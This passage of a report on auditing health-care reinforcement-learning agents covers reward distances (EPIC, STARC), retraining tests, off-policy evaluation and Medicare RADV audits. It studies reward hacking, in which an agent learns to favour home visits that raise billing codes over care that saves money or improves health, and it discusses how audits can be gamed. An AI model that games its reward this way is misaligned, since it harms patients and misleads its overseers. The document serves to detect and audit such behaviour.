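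In the earlier choice between a home visit, medication management and a phone call, the proxy's EPIC distance from the true reward is about 0.04 if home visits bring a coding gain of $3, and about 0.84 if they bring $100. Both proxies are hackable under the strict definition, but the distances show that the $3 proxy is nearly right and the $100 proxy is badly wrong.

EPIC ignores how patients' conditions actually change from week to week, so two rewards that both track how sick people are can look close even if they favor different actions. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, proposed a family of distances that address this. One version replaces each reward with the average of

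R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′)

over the states s′ that can follow, where V is the return to expect under some fixed policy. The result is how much better or worse an action is than following that policy. If the designer chooses current staff practice as the policy, the distance depends on what the agent could change and not on how sick its patients already are.

Skalse and colleagues proved that a STARC distance is zero exactly when two rewards rank all policies the same way. The distance also gives upper and lower bounds on how much true reward an agent could lose in the worst case by using the wrong function. Across 49,152 pairs of rewards for small random environments, STARC's correlation with the actual loss was 0.856, compared with 0.778 for EPIC. But the estimates can be poor in more complex settings. For a simulated robot arm, two equivalent rewards with a true distance of 0 had an estimated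 distance of about 0.90. The measure still put five rewards in the right order, so a designer should trust the order more than the estimated distances.

Logged health care data can also weaken EPIC's guarantee, in proportion to how much more often an agent would encounter a situation than the data include it. The Medicaid agent recommended substance use support 26 percent of the time, while staff had chosen it less than 0.1 percent of the time. The guarantee would therefore be weaker by a factor of more than 260, making it practically useless.

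The larger problem is that nobody has the true reward to compare against. EPIC is easy to use on tasks with a known goal. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), for example, used it to check rewards computed by a vision-language model. Gleave and colleagues acknowledge that such a comparison is rarely possible outside benchmarks. They suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods and trusting the larger clusters of similar rewards. That is bad advice for claims data, where methods can agree because they all learned from the same inflated billing codes.

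It is more useful to compare two versions of the designer's own reward, one computed with V24 and one with V28. A distance near zero means that the change in formula hardly affects what the agent should do. A large distance means that the payment formula is causing error, even though the true reward remains unknown. The designer could also compare the full reward with a version that leaves out every field that affects what someone is paid, but that distance would include the loss of real information about health.

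Simulated records can supply the missing true reward. *Strategic Feature Selection* (2026) describes a free software package that generates realistic combinations of diagnoses for Americans aged 65 and over, based on self-reported health in a national survey. The user can add false codes in ten diagnosis groups that contribute most to the coding gap between Medicare Advantage and traditional Medicare, including diabetes, heart failure and morbid obesity. The package offers three levels of upcoding and can give the codes to anyone who lacks them or only to people who already have a milder form of the disease.

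A designer could compute the reward from the clean records and again from the upcoded ones, measure the difference, and see which of the other tests detect it. The package simulates diagnoses, but the designer would still have to add visits, deaths and the effects of outreach. A test that misses false codes the designer planted is unlikely to find the ones in real claims.

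## Auditing the trained policy

A designer can't determine how much damage a flaw does by testing only the data and the reward, because the damage depends on what the agent chooses. In the earlier example, the agent chooses between a home visit that truly saves $20 and medication management that saves $50. If each home visit also brings a coding gain of $25, and half of the past records are home visits, the reward is wrong by an average of $12.50 per record. The agent still chooses medication management, because the home visit scores only $45.

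Now suppose the coding gain is $100, but only one record in 100 is a home visit. The average error falls to $1 per record. With enough data, the agent still learns to send a nurse every time, which loses $30 of real savings per member. A designer who looked only at the average error would approve this reward and worry about the earlier one, which does no harm.

The tests below therefore look at what the agent does. The examples are invented unless they come from a named study.

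### Retraining with a different reward

The most direct test is to train the agent twice with the same records, algorithm and settings, changing only the payment-linked term in the reward. The designer then compares what the two agents recommend for members whose records neither agent trained on.

Suppose the original reward is expected cost minus actual cost, with expected cost based on the member's current risk score. In the second version, the designer fixes expected cost on the day the member joins the program, so a new diagnosis can't raise it. Each agent has 200 home visits to give to the same 1,000 members. The table counts each member once.

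| Members | Number | Visits from the original agent | Visits from the retrained agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recent hospital stay | 150 | 40 | 95 |
| No recent stay, but old diagnoses that nobody has recorded this year | 300 | 120 | 45 |
| Everyone else | 550 | 40 | 60 |

The original agent assigns 60 percent of its visits to people with diagnoses that the plan needs recorded again. The retrained agent assigns nearly half of its visits to people who have just been in the hospital.

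A group's total can stay the same while visits move between its members, so the designer should also count the members who gain or lose a visit. Suppose 90 members lose their visit and 90 others gain one. Some of that may be chance, because training usually involves random steps and two agents trained on the same reward can disagree. If retraining on the original reward moves 15 visits, the payment term probably explains most of the 90, but if it moves 80, the designer has mainly learned that the training is unstable.

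The designer can remove the payment-linked term or replace it. Removing it is simple, but diagnosis codes also carry information about health, so the agent's choices may change because it lost that information. Switching the risk formula from V24 to V28 isolates the effect of the payment formula. Replacing diagnosis codes with a risk score based on prescriptions tests the effect of coding more broadly.

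Zhao (2026) argues in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* that varying the reward and comparing the resulting policies should be a primary analysis. Researchers often treat this as a minor check, but if a small change in the reward produces a very different policy, they have found a problem with the reward and can't yet say which policy is better.

A large change doesn't show which agent is better. To find out, doctors could read the charts of the 180 members whose visits changed and judge who needed a visit, without knowing which agent chose whom. Payment may still influence both agents when the change is small, because both rely on the same diagnosis codes to tell members apart. To test for that influence, the designer can delete the codes that came only from chart reviews, run the trained agent again without retraining it, and see which members' recommendations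 change.

Both tests use members whose past care came from staff. Once an agent is in charge, its choices lead members into situations that the old records may hardly cover. Zhao makes this point about moving a policy to a new hospital, but it applies here too. Two agents that make the same choices for this week's members could make different ones for those members six months later.

### Splitting the gain

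If the reward rises after deployment, the increase could come from better health, more medical coding, a different set of patients, or better scores on a measure without better care. The designer can separate these sources by recalculating the gain with one removed at a time.

Suppose the reward combines savings with a bonus for lower blood pressure, and members served by the agent score $50 a year higher than a comparison group served by staff.

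| Change to the calculation, each added to the ones above | Remaining gain | What the change removes |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | |
| Use only diagnoses recorded before the agent started | $30 | $20 from coding |
| Include members who left, and weight both groups to the original mix of patients | $18 | $12 from different patients |
| Use the average of all blood pressure readings, not the first good one | $10 | $8 from better measured scores |

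The designer has to make each change in both groups. For example, some members of each group will have developed new illnesses, so ignoring new diagnoses in only one group would create a false difference.

The remaining $10 may reflect better health, but a plan can also lower its costs by withholding needed care. An auditor needs death records, survey answers or independent examinations to tell the two apart.

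The order of the corrections can affect how the gain is split among them. If the agent tends to keep members whose diagnoses are easy to add, part of the coding gain exists only because those members stayed, and whichever correction comes first will remove that part. With three corrections, the designer can calculate the split for all six possible orders and report the range.

This kind of split needs a comparison group, as Gupta's study of readmission penalties did, because a before-and-after comparison alone would attribute the effects of any other changes that year to the agent.

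### Why off-policy evaluation repeats the error

Before deployment, designers usually rely on off-policy evaluation. One common method, importance sampling, gives more weight to records in which staff happened to act as the agent would. Riachi and colleagues write the weight for one patient as a product over all the decisions:

weight = [π_agent(a₁ | s₁) ÷ π_staff(a₁ | s₁)] × [π_agent(a₂ | s₂) ÷ π_staff(a₂ | s₂)] × …

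An auditor can use records of past staff decisions to estimate the return the trained agent would earn. For each decision in a case, the auditor divides the probability that the agent would take the recorded action by the probability that staff would take it. Multiplying these fractions together gives the case's weight. The estimate is the average, across all cases, of the weight times the recorded return.

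Suppose staff chose the home visit with the $100 coding gain, from the earlier example, half the time. To evaluate an agent that always sends a nurse, each home visit record gets a weight of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2 and each medication record gets a weight of 0. The agent's estimated reward is 0.5 × 2 × $120 = $120 per member, compared with $85 for staff, a predicted gain of $35. But the agent's real savings are $20 per member, $15 less than the $35 staff save.

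A direct method, which predicts the reward of each action from past records, would also predict a reward of $120 for a home visit, and so would a doubly robust method. In the earlier notation, all of these methods estimate J(π) + E(π), the true return plus the error. Zhao advises treating agreement between estimators as a diagnostic, since the estimators can share the same faulty assumptions.

Off-policy evaluation can help an audit if the designer keeps the weights and replaces the recorded reward with an outcome that nobody is paid for. If someone had measured real savings, the same calculation would give $20 for the agent and $35 for staff.

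This repair works less well for long sequences of decisions. If the agent always picks one action and staff pick it half the time, only one member in 1,024 will have a record that matches the agent's choices for ten weeks in a row. In the Medicaid data on 168,000 members, that is about 164 people.

### Lessons from a sepsis agent

Off-policy evaluation can be doubtful even when the reward is based on a good outcome measure, as with the AI Clinician, a well-known agent from 2018. Komorowski and colleagues trained it to recommend fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure for patients with sepsis. Its reward was 100 points if the patient survived and −100 if they died, which avoids much of the trouble with rewards based on claims.

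According to Riachi and colleagues, the team grouped patients' conditions into states in 500 different ways, learned a policy for each grouping, and estimated each policy's value with a form of importance sampling. The team then kept the policy with the highest 95 percent lower confidence bound, a cautious estimate that should exceed the policy's true value only 5 percent of the time. But if all 500 policies were equally good, about 25 of the bounds would exceed the true value by chance, and choosing the highest bound would tend to select one of those.

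Komorowski and colleagues also tested the chosen policy on records from other hospitals, which guards against this kind of luck but doesn't solve the other problems. When the agent recommended treatments that doctors rarely chose, the estimate still depended on the few patients who had received them. Doctors may also have chosen treatments for reasons missing from the records. Jeter and colleagues (2019) challenged the work by examining the treatments the agent proposed for individual patients, which an average return can't show.

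Current standards require much more than a high estimated return. Zhao arranges the evidence in six steps, which the table restates. The paper doesn't single out payment rules, so the last column is this report's addition.

| Step | Zhao's question | Payment question to add |
|---|---|---|
| Formulation | Does the problem reflect real clinical decisions? | Who earns from each term in the reward? |
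| Identification | Can past data support the comparison? | Did payment affect who received each action? |
| Estimation | Does the policy improve expected outcomes? | Does the gain remain with an outcome that earns nobody money? |
| Stress testing | Does it still work after plausible changes? | Does a new payment formula change the policy? |
| Prospective study | Does it help in everyday work? | Are patients better off by an independent measure? |
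| Lifecycle | Does the benefit last after launch? | Has a new contract or coding tool changed the records? |

Zhao also proposes that each study publish an "evidence card" that lists every part of the reward, the people who chose it, and the highest step the study reached. By that standard, the study of the Medicaid agent tested on 318 members reached only the estimation step.

### A trial with independent outcomes

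A prospective trial can measure what happens to patients when staff use the agent. Zhao recommends working up to such a trial in stages, as the risk allows. In a silent deployment, for example, the agent makes recommendations that nobody acts on, so the designer can check for strange advice before it reaches a patient.

Researchers could measure the payment term's effect by randomly assigning members to the original agent or to the one retrained without that term. Comparing the original agent with staff alone would show whether it helps, but not whether a different reward would have helped more. The main outcome should be one that no contract pays for, such as whether members can manage daily tasks a year later, as judged by interviewers who don't know which agent served them.

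Suppose 12 percent of members have lost that ability after a year with the original agent and 10 percent with the retrained one. The number of members needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5 percent significance level, and the 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. With rates of 0.10 and 0.12, the formula gives about 3,800 members per group. Detecting a difference half as large, 10 against 11 percent, would take about 14,700.

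The two agents will often recommend the same thing for a member, and those cases reveal nothing about the effect of the payment term. Suppose the agents disagree about one member in five, and the 2-point difference occurs only among those members. In a trial of everyone, the overall difference would be 0.4 points, and each group would need about 90,000 members. Researchers would need far fewer people if they ran both agents first and randomized only the members the agents disagree about. They would screen about 38,000 people to find the roughly 7,600 they need.

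If nurses can't follow two agents in the same clinic, researchers may have to randomize whole clinics. Members of one clinic tend to resemble one another, so each adds less information. With 100 members per clinic and a correlation of 0.01 between members of the same clinic, the trial needs roughly twice as many members.

Researchers should follow everyone they randomized, including members who leave the plan. They should also record when staff override the agent, because Zhao points out that people and software jointly make the decisions that affect patients. If staff ignore both agents most of the time, the trial will find little difference between them, however bad the original reward is.

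Random assignment also lets auditors measure the agent's effect on coding. The groups start out equally healthy on average, so if the original agent's members end the year with higher risk scores but are no sicker by examination or survey, the agent has increased coding.

Some programs can test reminders and other low-risk actions more often by using a micro-randomized trial. In these trials, software repeatedly decides at random whether to send a person a message, and researchers measure the response to each one. But Zhao notes that such trials often measure a short-term behavior, such as answering a message, which may not lead to better health.

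### What these audits can't find

Comparing rewards or data sources doesn't reveal an error they all share. If clinics in a poor neighborhood rarely test for kidney disease, the claims, charts and laboratory data will all show few cases there. An agent retrained on any of these sources would neglect the same people, and the audit would find no disagreement. Someone would have to test a random sample of residents to find the undiagnosed cases.

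Some harms never enter a record. A member may stop answering the phone after too many calls, or a daughter may leave her job to care for a parent who got no home visit. Surveys can find such harms only if researchers think to ask about them. Riachi and colleagues warn that an agent allowed to choose tests might avoid regular blood tests because they could reveal a worsening infection. Counting the tests it orders would show that it avoids them, but not how many infections went undetected.

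Tests on a plan's members, including trials that recruit from the membership, cannot show how an agent affects people whom the plan discouraged from joining. CMS could find some of these people in other Medicare records, but people without insurance may be missing from those too.

A policy that passes a test can also fail it after a later correction, because stopping one kind of distortion can increase another, as happened in the simulated hospital. The designer should therefore repeat the tests after each correction.

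### What Medicare's audits check

The closest existing model is Medicare's Risk Adjustment Data Validation (RADV) audit program. CMS picks a sample of a plan's members, asks the plan for their medical records, and checks whether the records support the diagnoses that raised the plan's payment. CMS currently samples 35 to 200 members per contract, according to its memo to insurers, *Update on the Status of Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Data Validation Audits* (Ferraina, 2026). Plans may send up to two records for each condition, and one valid record is enough. CMS plans to give its coders AI tools, but certified human coders will make every decision that could lead a plan to owe money.

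An audit of training data could borrow RADV's use of random samples, original records and human judgment. But RADV checks only whether medical records support diagnosis codes, so it passes accurate codes like Mr. Smith's and doesn't examine which patients an agent helped. Its remedy is repayment, so a plan could repay CMS and leave unsupported codes in the files its agent learns from.

The audits are also slow. Ferraina acknowledges that CMS is several years behind and that the last significant recovery concerned payments from 2007, although federal estimates put overpayments at about $17 billion a year. Completed audits for 2011 through 2013 found overpayment rates of 5 to 8 percent. In May 2025, CMS announced that it would speed up the audits, and RISE's *CMS update* reports that the agency intended to hire 2,000 coders. According to CMS, the audits of 2020 payments began in March 2026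 and those of 2021 payments in May. Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods and Instructions* (2026) explains that plans had until August 28 to submit records for the audits of 2020 payments. A designer might retrain the agent many times before the findings arrive.

### The legal dispute over audits

A 2023 rule made the audits much more threatening to insurers in two ways. CMS would extrapolate the error rate in a sample to the whole contract, starting with payments from 2018, and it would not apply a correction called the fee-for-service adjuster (Federal Register, 2023).

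Extrapolation can save work, but small samples give imprecise estimates. Suppose a contract has 50,000 members, and unsupported codes cost Medicare an average of $500 per member, with a standard deviation of $2,000. A sample of 200 members would give an estimated total of $25 million, plus or minus about $14 million. With a sample of 35, the margin would be about $33 million, which is larger than the estimate. Analysis Group (2026), a consulting firm that does litigation work, also warns that extrapolation might magnify minor statistical errors. A designer who used audit samples to correct training data would face the same uncertainty.

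The adjuster concerns a mismatch between two sets of records. As the court explained in *Humana Inc. v. Becerra*, CMS uses traditional Medicare claims to estimate what a diagnosis costs, but in an audit it would pay plans only for diagnoses that medical records support. Suppose a disease adds $10,000 to a patient's yearly cost, and 10 percent of the codes for it in traditional Medicare are false. The average patient with the code then costs only $9,000 more. If CMS pays that amount and an audit removes every false code from the plan's records, the plan receives $1,000 too little for each patient who has the disease.

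If a plan removes false codes from its records after an agent has learned from them, the agent will underestimate how much patients who still have the codes need a visit. Designers should correct the training and deployment records together.

Humana sued over the rule, and a federal court in Texas vacated it in September 2025. Milliman's *Federal court vacates 2023 CMS final rule on RADV audits* (2025) explains that the judge ruled on procedure and did not decide whether the audit method was sound. The government appealed, and the Fifth Circuit's *Humana v. Kennedy* (2026) scheduling order set oral argument for October 5, 2026. The dispute continued later that month, according to Analysis Group.

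On November 16, CMS proposed changes to Medicare Advantage audits that it expects to recover about $9 billion per payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). The government had first expected the 2023 rule to recover $4.7 billion over ten years, Healthcare Dive reported. The proposed changes are part of a wider anti-fraud proposal that would also require Medicare Advantage plans to report providers they suspect of fraud, according to Vaidya's *CMS proposes sweeping reforms to curb healthcare fraud* (2026). The public can comment until January 19, 2027, so the audit rules may change again.

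### Who should audit, and who should pay?

Shi (2024), in *Monitoring for Waste*, studied Medicare audits of hospital claims, in which contractors reviewed whether care had been necessary. Every dollar Medicare spent on this monitoring saved the government $24 to $29. Most of the savings came from care that hospitals stopped providing, rather than from money they returned, and Shi found no evidence that this harmed patients. Hospitals' administrative costs rose, mostly at the start, partly because they bought technology to judge whether care was necessary.

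The result suggests that a credible threat of an audit can change behavior well beyond the cases auditors review. It doesn't show that audits would make claims a better measure of health, because Shi measured savings, hospitals' responses and patients' health, but not the quality of data for training software. Hospitals spent money on compliance, and if auditors tested every agent in the same predictable way, vendors could similarly buy tools to pass the test without fixing the reward.

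The contractors in Shi's study earned a share of the money they recovered, which gave them a reason to look for expensive claims. If an auditor of care agents were paid this way, it would have little reason to look for a patient who should have had a nurse's visit, because finding that patient recovers no money. An auditor whom the vendor hires and can dismiss has a reason to overlook problems, since it may lose the next contract if it finds too many. A fixed fee from a public agency or a shared fund would avoid both incentives, though the auditors' work would still need random checks.

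Access to data may be harder to arrange. The vendor has the reward and the training code, while the plan has the contracts and many of the claims. CMS can follow Medicare members who change plans, which neither company can do alone. An outside auditor would need material from all three, a secure place to work with patient records, and permission to publish unfavorable results.

University researchers could run the audit if the companies agreed, but those with the most to hide would be the least likely to agree. CMS is better placed to require access to the agents that Medicare plans use, and an independent group could run the tests under contract. CMS also pays the plans and wants to limit spending, so it shouldn't be the only one choosing which health outcomes the audit measures. A designer who already has the training records can retrain the agent without anyone's permission.
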